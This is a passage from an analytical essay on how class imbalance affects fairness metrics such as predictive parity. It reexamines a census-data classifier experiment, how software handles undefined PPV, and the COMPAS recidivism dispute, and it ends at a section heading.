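One way to transform a result is to swap the positive and negative actual outcomes while keeping the predictions the same. True positives then swap with false positives, and false negatives with true negatives. PPV becomes 1 − PPV in each group, so the PPV gap keeps its size but changes sign. The IR becomes 1 − IR.

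The other is to swap the predictions, so that the classifier flags only the people it had not flagged before. True positives swap with false negatives, and false positives swap with true negatives. The new PPV is FN/(FN+TN) in the old counts, which is 1 minus the old NPV. The new PPV gap therefore has the same size as the old NPV gap, with the opposite sign. The IR stays the same because the outcomes do not change.

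Both exchanges keep the group sizes the same, and each pairs every result on the list with exactly one result. So if all results are equally likely, a zero PPV gap is as likely at IR as at 1 − IR, and as likely as a zero NPV gap. The same argument applies to gaps within a tolerance. For example, at any IR, a PPV gap smaller than 0.05 is exactly as likely as an NPV gap smaller than 0.05.

Exchanging the outcomes reverses the PPV histogram, so the histograms at IR and 1 − IR can differ only if they are asymmetric. The same is true when the groups exchange sizes. The failures of fairness symmetry, IR symmetry and group-share symmetry, three of the seven in the results table, therefore all result from the same asymmetry. It occurs only when the groups differ in size and IR is not 1/2, so an auditor comparing two equally large groups can ignore all three.

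More seriously, the count cannot show the asymmetry derived earlier from Bayes' rule, that rare positives limit the NPV gap much more than the PPV gap. That asymmetry holds for classifiers that are no worse than chance, but the full list also includes, for every result where the classifier beats chance, one where it makes the opposite predictions and does worse than chance.

Removing the worse-than-chance results from the hand count brings the asymmetry back. With 1 positive and 27 negatives, the TPR is below the FPR in exactly the 27 results in which the classifier misses the positive and flags somebody else. That leaves 29 results per group and 841 pairs. The percentage of pairs with a gap of exactly zero is then:

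| | 14 positives, 14 negatives per group | 1 positive, 27 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| PPV, all results | 1.9 | 24.1 |
| NPV, all results | 1.9 | 24.1 |
| PPV, no worse than chance | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| NPV, no worse than chance | 4.1 | 86.8 |

All 729 ties at a PPV of 0 have disappeared, because each required a worse-than-chance result in both groups. Exact predictive parity is now slightly harder to reach with rare positives than with balanced classes. Exact negative predictive parity holds in 730 of the 841 pairs.

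The rise in perfect fairness that Brzezinski and colleagues report holds for both parities under their assumptions, but it deserves much more weight for NPV, where it becomes stronger when the list contains only plausible classifiers. The rise in exact PPV ties depends on classifiers that nobody would knowingly use.

### Is every result equally likely?

Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that equal likelihood is a strong assumption. They accept that people are unlikely to use a classifier that does worse than a "majority stub", a rule that always predicts the more common class. They still include every possible result, mainly because doing so "relies on fewer assumptions", since what counts as good enough differs between applications. They add that people working with imbalanced data often accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of the rare class, and that a classifier on a continuous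 data stream can be mostly wrong for a while after conditions change.

The point about accuracy is correct but does not justify including results that are worse than chance. If 5% of customers are fraudsters, a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 is right 89.5% of the time, which is less than the stub's 95%, but the classifier is still far better than chance. The point about changing data does justify including some worse-than-chance results, but not nearly as many as the count contains.

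The assumption that all results are equally likely is also more specific than it sounds. Once the numbers of positives and negatives in a group are fixed, it means that the TPR and FPR are independent and that each is equally likely to take any possible value from 0 to 1. About half of all classifiers would then be worse than chance in any given group, and only about a quarter would be no worse than chance in both groups.

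Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never mind the metrics—what about the uncertainty?*, use the same flat starting point for a different purpose. They study the uncertainty in a classifier's measured performance, and choose flat priors for the two error rates because they have no other relevant information. They then update on the classifier's results. For example, after a test in which it was right about 16 of 20 positives and 32 of 40 negatives, worse-than-chance performance has very little probability left. That seems the better use of a flat prior, which is reasonable when nobody knows anything about the classifier. An auditor always knows something, because she has the confusion matrix.

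Brzezinski and colleagues suggest that later studies could assign different probabilities to different results. Restricting the list to classifiers that are no worse than chance, as above, is a crude way to do this, but it is enough to reveal a difference between two measures that are the same in the original count.

### Does it matter that there are only 56 cases?

Brzezinski and colleagues also warn that such a small total may exaggerate how often gaps are exactly zero or undefined, but say that the entries in their results table hold for datasets of any size.

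Using only 56 cases greatly exaggerates the chance of an exact tie in PPV. With ten times as many people in each group, that chance falls from 24.1% to 0.9% in the imbalanced data (10 positives and 270 negatives per group) and from 1.9% to about 0.04% in the balanced data (140 of each). The reply still holds, since ties remain over 20 times as common in the imbalanced data. Undefined values also become rarer. The classifier flags nobody in one of the four possible results for a group with one positive and one negative, compared with one of 121 for a group with ten of each.

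Whether two rates can tie exactly may depend on a single person. Lovell and colleagues show that with 20 positives and 40 negatives, a classifier's TPR equals its FPR in 21 possible results. With one more negative, they are equal only when the classifier flags nobody or everybody. Equal opportunity, which requires equal TPRs across groups, is fragile in the same way. With 14 positives in each group, the TPRs tie in 6.7% of pairs. If one group has 15 positives instead, the TPRs can tie only at 0 and 1, and the chance drops to 0.8%. PPV ties are less fragile because they depend on how the flagged cases divide into true and false positives, not on group size. Their chance stays at 1.9% when the extra positive is added.

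For these reasons, the share of results within a tolerance is more informative than the share at exactly zero, and it does not shrink to zero as groups grow. Suppose the groups are very large and have the same base rate, and each TPR and FPR is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then the chance of a PPV gap smaller than 0.05 is about 12% at a base rate of 1/2 and about 61% at 1/28. The figures for NPV are identical by the label-swapping argument.

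Class imbalance makes an approximate pass easier on both parities, even without the implausible classifiers that are worse than chance in at least one group. The probability of an approximate pass rises from about 21% to about 50% for PPV and from about 21% to 100% for NPV. It reaches 100% for NPV because no gap can then exceed 1/28, or 0.036.

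## Six classifiers on census data: when predictions set the denominator

The count of all possible results gives a careful classifier and an absurd one the same weight. Brzezinski and colleagues therefore trained six real classifiers to see whether the properties they had derived would appear in practice. The two predictive parities were again the least stable measures. The paper's supplement suggests that this was because most of the classifiers flagged hardly anyone when positives were rare.

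### The experiment

The data come from UCI Adult, a standard collection of US census records. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, so high earners are the positive class, and the two groups are women and men. Brzezinski and colleagues drew samples of 1,100 people, half of them women, at 15 imbalance ratios from 0.01 to 0.99, with the same base rate for women and men in each sample. At an imbalance ratio of 0.1, there are 55 high earners and 495 others of each sex. (The paper illustrates this with figures that fit a sample with 10% women, apparently by mistake.) Because the base rates are equal, any PPV gap between women and men must come from a difference in error rates or from chance.

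They trained k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network on each sample, all with scikit-learn's default settings. They repeated this for 50 random splits, training on 67% of the people and testing on the other 33%, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of each gap.

Accuracy equality and statistical parity were the most stable. Equal opportunity became unstable when there were few positives, and predictive equality when there were few negatives. Predictive parity and negative predictive parity were less stable than all four of these measures. A companion experiment held the IR at 0.5 and varied the share of women from 0.01 to 0.99. All six measures behaved much alike in it, so class imbalance mattered more than the relative size of the groups.

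### Predicted and actual outcomes as denominators

Brzezinski and colleagues give two reasons why the predictive parities are unstable. These measures can take few distinct values at extreme imbalance ratios, and they divide by the number of examples predicted to be in a class rather than the number actually in it.

The denominators of TPR and FPR are the numbers of actual positives and actual negatives in the data. An auditor who knows the outcomes can check these counts before anyone trains a classifier, and collect more cases if they are too small. PPV and NPV instead use the numbers of positive and negative predictions, which nobody knows until the classifier has run and which differ between classifiers tested on the same people.

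The supplement makes it possible to work out how much they differ. For every classifier except the neural network, it lists the TPR and the AUC. AUC normally means the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 indicates no skill. The AUC in these tables is the average of the TPR and the TNR, which is what it reduces to when someone calculates it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. (At an IR of 0.5, naive Bayes has a TPR of 0.337 and an AUC of 0.636, which implies a TNR of 0.935. The geometric mean of the two rates is then 0.561, exactly the figure in the supplement.) The TPR and TNR together give the average number of people flagged in a test set of 363:

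| | IR 0.01 | IR 0.10 | IR 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 4 | 36 | 182 |
| Flagged by k-nearest neighbours | 0 | 16 | 186 |
| Flagged by random forest | 1 or fewer | 17 | 182 |
| Flagged by logistic regression | about 1 | 12 | 177 |
| Flagged by decision tree | about 5 | 40 | 182 |
| Flagged by naive Bayes | about 250 | 23 | 73 |

At an IR of 0.01, the TPR has the same denominator for every classifier, about two high earners in each group. The PPV's denominator ranges from zero to more than a hundred people per group.

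At this IR, k-nearest neighbours has an AUC of 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.000, which means it flagged essentially nobody in any of the 50 splits. The random forest found 2.9% of the high earners. Each test set has about four of them, so the forest found roughly six out of 200 across all the splits, and those 200 are the same 11 people counted repeatedly.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.500 calculated in this way may still have learned something. By default, these classifiers flag people whose estimated chance of being positive is above one half, and few people reach that level when only 1% of the training data are positive. The scores might still rank high earners above others, in which case a lower threshold would produce some useful flags.

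Naive Bayes, by contrast, flagged about 70% of everyone. It caught 86% of the high earners, but only about 1.4% of its flags were correct, barely more than the base rate. If the flags were divided fairly evenly between women and men, both PPVs would have been close to zero in every split, and the gap between them would have been small and steady. The PPV gap could therefore be stable for a classifier that flagged most people, erratic for one that flagged few, and undefined for one that flagged no one, even at the same IR and on the same people.

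Negative predictive parity has the same problem when negatives are rare. At an IR of 0.99, k-nearest neighbours flagged everyone. The random forest left about one person unflagged per test set, the decision tree about four and naive Bayes about 220. Most of the instability in NPV must come from high IRs, since the NPV gap can vary only a little when positives are rare.

### How a rising threshold shrinks the flagged pool

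When a classifier flags k people, changing one flagged person's outcome changes the PPV by 1/k. The change is one percentage point with 100 flags and 100 percentage points with one flag.

Suppose a test set contains 180 women and 180 men, with two high earners in each group, about as many as in the experiment at an IR of 0.01. A classifier scores everyone. Among the women, the high earners have the second- and fourth-highest scores, and among the men the highest and the ninth-highest. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises and the number flagged in each group falls from ten to zero. (To keep the example simple, equal numbers of women and men pass each threshold.)

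| Flagged in each group | PPV, women | PPV, men | PPV gap | TPR gap | NPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.006 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, but depending on the threshold, an auditor would report perfect predictive parity, a moderate gap in favor of women, the largest possible gap in favor of men, or no result. Dropping one person from each flagged pool changes the gap from 0 to −1.

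The TPR gap also jumps, because each group has only two high earners. More data would fix that but would not necessarily stabilize the PPV gap. If each group had 200 high earners among 18,000 people and the classifier still flagged only one or two people per group, the TPR gap could not exceed 0.01, but the PPV gap could still be 1.

A count that weights all results equally does not show this dependence on the classifier. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted the confusion matrices that leave each measure undefined. For a group of n people, there are n + 1 such matrices for each of PPV, NPV, TPR and FPR, and none for accuracy. With 180 people, that is 181 of about a million possible matrices, or one in 5,551. By this count, an undefined PPV and an undefined TPR are equally rare. In the experiment, however, k-nearest neighbours produced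 an undefined PPV almost every time, while its TPR was undefined only when a group had no high earners in the test set.

### A classifier that never flags anyone

The behavior of k-nearest neighbours at an IR of 0.01 is worth following through all six measures. If a classifier flags nobody, TP and FP are both zero, every actual positive is a false negative and every actual negative is a true negative. In a group with base rate π, the results are:

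| Measure | Rate in each group | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | PPV = 0/0 | Undefined |
| Negative predictive parity | NPV = 1 − π | π(B) − π(A) |
| Equal opportunity | TPR = 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | FPR = 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy equality | Accuracy = 1 − π | π(B) − π(A) |
| Statistical parity | Share flagged = 0 | 0 |

When the base rates are equal, as in these samples, the classifier is perfectly fair on every measure except predictive parity, apart from small differences in how a random split divides the high earners. It is also right about 99% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, it passes the same five tests whenever the base rates are less than five percentage points apart. For the two groups of bank borrowers, with default rates of 40% and 20%, it would fail negative predictive parity and accuracy equality, with a gap of 0.20 on each. Both gaps would come entirely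 from the difference in default rates, since the classifier makes the same prediction for everyone.

These passes are partly justified, because a classifier that flags nobody treats the two groups alike and, if a flag leads to an investigation, causes no wrongful ones. But it uses no information about anyone and does nothing for the people a useful classifier would have helped. If the flag were for a disease, for example, every patient in both groups would go undiagnosed.

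The example also helps explain why statistical parity was stable in the experiment. A random forest that flags at most one person in a test set of 363 can hardly produce a difference in flag rates, because one flag changes a group's rate by only about 0.006. We can't infer much from this stability about whether the forest would be fair if it flagged enough people to be useful.

When base rates are equal, this classifier passes five of the six tests. The result of the sixth, predictive parity, is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero, so an auditor's conclusion depends on how she or her software handles that case.

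### How to report an undefined value

The choice can reverse the verdict. Suppose an auditor tests a very cautious classifier on ten splits. In six of them it flags nobody. In one it flags a single woman, correctly. In two it flags a single man, also correctly. In the last it flags one woman correctly and one man wrongly. Three common treatments give three different PPV gaps:

| Treatment | PPV gap (women − men) |
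|---|---|
| Drop every split in which either PPV is undefined | 1.00 |
| Set each undefined PPV to 0, then average the gaps | 0 |
| Add up the flags from all splits, then calculate PPV once | 0.33 |

Dropping the splits with an undefined PPV leaves only the last one, which shows the largest possible gap. Replacing undefined PPVs with zero makes the classifier appear perfectly fair, because the splits in which only a man was flagged cancel those in which women had the higher PPV. Pooling the splits gives a PPV of 2/2 for women and 2/3 for men.

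In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz found a similar spread in a real text classifier, without comparing groups. They divided the data into four parts, or folds, with four positives in each, and tested on each fold in turn. The classifier flagged nothing in one fold. Its F-measure, which combines PPV and TPR, was 68% if they averaged both rates over the folds and counted the undefined PPV as zero, 91% if they skipped that fold, and 77% if they pooled the counts. They recommend pooling because it had almost no bias in simulations. They also warn that substituting zeros can bias research towards classifiers that produce more false positives, since those rarely fail to flag anything.

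Pooling is a sensible default, but in this experiment 50 pooled flags might come from only a handful of people. The 50 random splits all use the same 1,100 people, and each person appears in about 16 test sets, whereas in the folds that Forman and Scholz used, each case appears in exactly one.

Software often makes the choice without the auditor noticing. The source code of the fairness toolkit AIF360 sets an undefined PPV to 0, so a classifier that never flags anyone has a PPV gap of zero and passes predictive parity too. The toolkit also sets an undefined false discovery rate to 0, although that rate is 1 minus the PPV. If a classifier flags people only in group A, group B gets a PPV of 0, which would mean all of its flags are wrong, and a false discovery rate of 0, which would mean none are.

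In the documentation for scikit-learn 1.2, the version line that Brzezinski and colleagues used, *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* also returns 0 by default, with a warning, when precision is undefined. Their paper does not explain how they treated undefined values. For k-nearest neighbours at an IR of 0.01, that choice determines whether the gap is a perfectly stable zero or undefined. The instability they plotted at the extremes may therefore depend partly on a software default.

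Several R packages handle this more carefully. The function in mlr3measures' *ppv* returns "not a number" unless the user chooses another value. The one in tidymodels' *class precision* (2025) warns that precision is undefined and states how many actual positives there were, which helps to distinguish a classifier that missed five people from one whose data contained no actual positives. According to a reply to a user in GitHub's *Fairmodels produce issue for output variable as protected variable*, that toolkit omits undefined measures from its fairness check to avoid showing false information. However, a reader who sees no bar for predictive parity might easily assume that there was no problem.

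An undefined PPV is best reported as undefined. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) informally describes PPV as how much meaning one can give to a positive prediction, and with no positive predictions there is nothing to interpret. A report should also give the number of people flagged in each group, because a PPV based on one or two flags is little better than none. If a classifier flags one person and is right, the PPV is 1, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 1.

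Bootstrap intervals, which Smith and colleagues provide in their package, need the same care. A bootstrap repeatedly draws samples from the test data with replacement. If a group contains only one flagged person, about 37% of these samples will contain no flagged person from that group, so the software has to drop those samples or fill in a number. With five flagged people, the share of such samples falls below 1%.

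Briscoe and colleagues propose avoiding undefined values by adding a few imaginary cases to each cell of a small group's confusion matrix, divided in the same proportions as in the rest of the data. This brought the measures closer to their full-group values in all of their experiments. But if the classifier flagged nobody in the small group, all of that group's flags are imaginary, so its PPV necessarily equals the comparison group's and the gap is zero. With a few real flags, the method still pulls the gap towards zero. That may be reasonable for estimating a small group's performance, but not for testing whether its performance differs.

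### How far the results carry

Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, which has been criticized, and call for more experiments, particularly on images and text. The default settings matter at least as much, because people who work with rare outcomes usually lower the threshold or give the rare class more weight in training, and either would enlarge the flagged pool.

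At extreme IRs, the results also depend on how individual classifiers behave. With an IR of 0.01, each classifier had about seven high earners to learn from. The TPR of naive Bayes was 0.86 at that IR and 0.91 at 0.02, then fell to 0.33 at 0.05. A trend in fairness across these three points would reflect the behavior of naive Bayes on tiny samples more than the properties of any fairness measure.

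Two newer experiments are relevant to this result, though neither repeats it. Briscoe and colleagues trained a random forest on Folktables, a newer collection of census data, to predict incomes above $50,000. For each of several racial groups, they drew a million random samples at each size from 5 to 150 people. They found substantial distortion in samples of fewer than 50 people and very little by about 100. These figures refer to group size, but the number of people flagged matters more for PPV. A classifier that flags 1% of people would flag an average of one person in a group of 100.

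The simulation in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) varied the size of the groups instead of the classes. It made the predictions worse for a minority group and measured fairness with a rank-based score. When the minority was a very small share of the data, the score was comparatively high, but statistical tests still detected the disparity. This supports reporting both the size of a gap and the statistical evidence for it.

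Neither experiment separates the effect of class imbalance from that of small numbers, and the design of the Adult experiment makes this impossible. Brzezinski and colleagues kept every sample at 1,100 people so that differences in size would not affect the comparison, so a low IR always comes with very few positives. At an IR of 0.01, the decision tree flagged between two and three people per group, and about 23% of its flags were correct, so the standard error of the PPV gap was roughly 0.37. With 100 times as many people and the same IR and error rates, it would flag about 260 per group, and the standard error would be about 0.04.

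## COMPAS: one tool scoring a common outcome and a rare one

In the census experiment, whenever positives were rare, they were also few in number, so the effect of imbalance was hard to separate from chance. COMPAS makes this easier because it scores the risk of any reoffending, which is common, separately from the risk of violent reoffending, which is rare, and public records are available for thousands of defendants.

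### The dispute and the data

The company Northpointe built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) around 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None is about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It compared error rates (FPR and FNR) and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally predictive for Black and white defendants, as measured by PPV and NPV, and therefore unbiased.

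The counts come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists treated a medium or high score as a flag. They counted a defendant as reoffending if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years, and used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The positive class is therefore people with a new arrest, which is not quite the same as people who committed a new crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a processing mistake in the files that also affects the data on violent reoffending.

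| | Any reoffending, Black | Any reoffending, white | Violent reoffending, Black | Violent reoffending, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 | 273 | 77 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 | 1,043 | 380 |
| Not flagged but reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 | 170 | 129 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 | 1,692 | 1,679 |
| All defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,178 | 2,265 |

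### From the common outcome to the rare one

These counts give the following rates, in percent. Each gap is the Black rate minus the white rate, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| | Any, Black | Any, white | Gap | Violent, Black | Violent, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| PPV | 63.0 | 59.1 | 3.8 | 20.7 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
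| NPV | 65.0 | 71.2 | −6.1 | 90.9 | 92.9 | −2.0 |
| FNR | 28.0 | 47.7 | −19.7 | 38.4 | 62.6 | −24.2 |
| FPR | 44.8 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 18.5 | 19.7 |

The NPV gap is 6.1 points for any reoffending and 2.0 points for violent reoffending, but the FNR gap rises from 19.7 points to 24.2. With a tolerance of 5 points, the general score fails negative predictive parity and the violent score passes, even though the violent score missed 63% of white violent reoffenders and 38% of Black ones.

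Chance is still a problem here, though a smaller one than in the census experiment. There were only 206 white violent reoffenders, so the 95% confidence interval for the violent FNR gap runs from about 16 to 32 points, and that gap's apparent growth could easily be noise. The fall in the NPV gap is harder to explain by chance. The safest reading is that the NPV gap shrank by two thirds and the FNR gap showed no sign of a similar fall.

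COMPAS missed a much larger share of white violent reoffenders than Black ones, yet its NPV was higher for white defendants because a smaller share of them reoffended. The higher miss rate lowered the white NPV and the lower base rate raised it, so the two effects partly cancelled. If COMPAS had missed 38% of white violent reoffenders, the same share as for Black defendants, and its FPRs had stayed the same, it would have missed 79 white reoffenders instead of 129, and the white NPV would have risen to 95.5%. Equalizing the miss rates would therefore have more than doubled the NPV gap, to 4.6 points.

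PPV, by contrast, falls by about two thirds in both groups when the outcome is violent reoffending rather than any reoffending, but the gap between the groups stays at nearly four points. That gap is larger relative to the lower PPVs. Flagged Black defendants were about 6% more likely than flagged white defendants to reoffend at all, and about 23% more likely to reoffend violently.

*Machine Bias* called the score "remarkably unreliable" for violent crime because only 20% of the people it flagged went on to commit one, compared with 61% for any crime. Most of that difference arises because violent reoffending was rarer, with a base rate of 11% compared with 45% for any reoffending. A flag multiplied the odds of any reoffending by 1.94 and the odds of violent reoffending by 1.89, so in both cases people who reoffended were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as people who did not.

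A low PPV still matters to anyone who acts on the flag. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge saw that COMPAS rated Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, a high risk for violence. The judge rejected a plea deal in which the prosecutor had recommended a year in jail, and instead sentenced Zilly to two years in prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, after Northpointe's founder testified to not having designed the tool for sentencing. A judge who knew only that the PPVs were equal across groups would not have known that in Broward County, about four in five defendants with a medium or high violence score had no new violent arrest within two years.

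The comparison between the two outcomes is an illustration, not a controlled test. The scores come from different scales, the samples differ in size, and COMPAS flagged 49% of these defendants on the general scale but 33% on the violent one. If the general score had kept its error rates but been applied at the base rates for violent reoffending, its NPV gap would have been 1.7 points, close to the 2.0 observed for the violent score. The lower base rates are therefore enough to account for the fall in the NPV gap. The PPV gap would have been 2.4 points, so it stayed nearly constant in the real data partly because the scales differ.

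### Why equal PPVs require unequal error rates

Northpointe's defense and ProPublica's criticism can both be based on correct figures, because PPV, the error rates and the base rate are mathematically related. Chouldechova expressed this relationship as an identity.

Solving the odds form of the PPV formula for the FPR, and writing the TPR as 1−FNR, gives

FPR = π/(1−π) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

For any reoffending, the three factors multiply to 0.448 for Black defendants (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) and 0.235 for white defendants (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523), which match the FPRs in the table.

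If PPV were exactly equal in the two groups, the middle factor would be the same for both, but the first would still be 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. If the FNRs were also equal, the FPR would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If the FPRs were equal instead, COMPAS would have to flag a share of white reoffenders 1.63 times as large as its share of Black reoffenders. Both error rates could be equal only if the base rates were equal too, or if the tool never wrongly flagged anyone.

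The constraint is just as strong for violent reoffending, where the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds is 1.62, almost the same as for reoffending in general.

In December 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* covered Chouldechova's result and related research, and reported that the disparity followed from the test's design. The disparity is inevitable only for a tool that keeps PPV equal while base rates differ. A tool could instead have equal error rates and unequal PPVs. If COMPAS had wrongly flagged 32% of non-reoffenders and missed 37% of reoffenders in both groups, as it did among all defendants together, its PPVs would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants.

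The identity also doesn't determine how the imbalance divides between the two kinds of error, because it fixes only the ratio of FPR to TPR in each group, and many pairs of rates have the same ratio. The pattern in Broward County, with more false flags for Black defendants and more missed reoffenders among white defendants, depends on the spread of scores and on where the cutoff lies.

### Calibration and predictive parity

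Calibration requires Black and white defendants with the same score to reoffend equally often, whereas predictive parity compares averages over everyone above a cutoff.

The difference is clearest at the lowest possible cutoff, which flags everybody. PPV then equals the base rate, which is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so predictive parity fails by 12 points however well calibrated the score is. A higher cutoff removes low-scoring defendants, who are a larger share of the white group, and this brings the two PPVs closer together. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and that it satisfied predictive parity at cutoffs of 5 or higher but not at lower ones.

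Even at the usual cutoff, some of the PPV gap comes from the mix of scores. In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers reanalyzed the Broward data. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reported the percentage of defendants at each risk level who had a new arrest:

| Risk level | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
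|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 29 | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 56 | 53 | 27 | 22 |
| High | 75 | 73 | 47 | 38 |

When the outcome was any arrest, Black and white defendants with the same label, medium or high, were arrested at nearly the same rate. But 46% of the flagged Black defendants had a high score, compared with 32% of the flagged white defendants. If the arrest rate had been exactly 55% at medium risk and 75% at high risk in both groups, the different mix alone would have produced PPVs of 64.2% for Black defendants and 61.4% for white defendants, a gap of 2.8 points. The actual gap in this file was 5.5 points, so the mix explains about half of it.

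That gap is larger than the 3.8 points in the full tables because Flores and colleagues used a smaller file of 5,278 defendants. With a tolerance of 0.05, the general score meets predictive parity in the full tables but not in the smaller file, although both come from the same county records and use the same cutoff.

COMPAS is more clearly miscalibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with only 47.5% of women with the same label. A judge who assumes the label means the same risk for both sexes will therefore be too harsh on women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

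### Northpointe's case

Northpointe held that the score was fair because flagged Black defendants were about as likely to reoffend as flagged white defendants. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company described the different error rates as a natural consequence of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores. It also argued that FPR and FNR were of no practical use to officials, who see a score before they know the outcome. The identity supports Northpointe's explanation of the error rates. Its argument about practical use is true of a judge deciding how far to trust a particular score, but a court or legislature deciding whether to adopt the tool has good reason to ask how many people it will wrongly flag.

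Northpointe also accused the journalists of confusing "model errors", its name for FPR and FNR, with "target population errors", which are 1−PPV and 1−NPV. ProPublica denied this, and it had indeed calculated FPR and FNR, but its wording was confusing. The table in *Machine Bias* gives 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants under "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which a reader could easily take as shares of those with the label. A later ProPublica reply made this mistake itself, giving 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom the tool had misclassified. The correct shares were 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the misclassified share was slightly higher for white defendants.

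Northpointe also objected to the cutoff, arguing that counting medium scores as flags inflated the FPR. Flores and colleagues recalculated with only high scores as flags, and the FPR fell from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the ratio between the groups rose from 1.9 to 2.9. ProPublica likewise found a threefold difference at this cutoff and called the disparity starker. The higher cutoff also missed far more reoffenders (62% of Black and 80% of white reoffenders). Chouldechova considers such a high cutoff hard to reconcile with research that weights a missed reoffender 2.6 to more than 15 times as heavily as a false flag.

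### The case for calibration

Unlike Northpointe, Flores and colleagues objected to any test based on a single cutoff, because COMPAS estimates probabilities at three levels of risk and does not predict which people will reoffend. They compared it to car insurance, where nobody expects the insurer to say which drivers will crash. They also complained that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, whereas the journalists had studied defendants awaiting trial. This difference matters for judging the tool in general, but Broward County did use the scales on defendants awaiting trial.

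They tested for bias using standards from educational and psychological testing, under which a score is unbiased if a given value predicts the same average outcome in each group. They fitted regression models to see whether race still helped to predict arrest after accounting for age, sex and the COMPAS score. Race made no statistically significant difference to the prediction of any arrest or of violent arrest, and the score's relationship with arrest did not differ significantly by race. They concluded that there was no evidence of racial bias in the score's predictions, but said they were not endorsing COMPAS or its use in sentencing.

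The evidence is strong for any arrest, where the rates at each level are close, but weaker for violent arrest. Among defendants with a high violence score, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants had a new violent arrest. With the score, age and sex held fixed, the estimated odds of violent arrest were 24% higher for Black defendants. That estimate was not statistically significant, but only 17% of the people in the file had a new violent arrest, and a rare outcome makes real differences harder to detect. Failing to find miscalibration is therefore weaker evidence of calibration for the violent score than for the general one.

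### ProPublica's reply

ProPublica's journalists accepted that PPV was similar in the two groups but asked readers to consider the defendants' position. They noted that COMPAS flagged more Black defendants than reoffended (59% versus 51%) and fewer white defendants than reoffended (35% versus 39%). False flags were therefore more common than missed reoffenders among Black defendants, while the reverse was true among white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told them that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

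Comparing flags with outcomes is less informative for the violent score, which flagged too many people in both groups. It flagged 41% of Black defendants, about three times the share who reoffended violently, and 20% of white defendants, a little over twice the share. The difference in FPR, however, is present at both base rates. On either scale, a Black defendant who would not reoffend was about twice as likely as a white one to be flagged.

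The journalists cited a regression to answer the charge that they had ignored base rates. After adjusting for criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues objected that a score cannot depend on an arrest that has not yet happened. The regression describes how scores differ among people with similar records and outcomes, but it does not test whether a given score means the same risk for both groups.

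ProPublica also wrongly inferred from the likelihood ratios, 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. A higher score raised the odds of reoffending by a larger factor for white defendants, but from a lower starting point. The resulting odds were about 1.45 to 1 for white defendants and 1.70 to 1 for Black defendants, which correspond to the PPVs of 59% and 63%.

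Chouldechova strengthens the argument about defendants by showing how error rates would affect sentences under a simple rule. If every flagged defendant got ten months more than every unflagged one, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would be ten months multiplied by the FPR gap. With the general score's gap of 21.4 points, the Black defendants would serve 2.1 months more on average. Among those who would reoffend, the difference would be 2.0 months. Neither figure depends on whether PPV is equal. If a flag led to treatment or support instead of a longer sentence, the same gaps would cause white reoffenders to miss out on help more often.

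## When only the base rate changes: a COMPAS data error and a 2026 analysis

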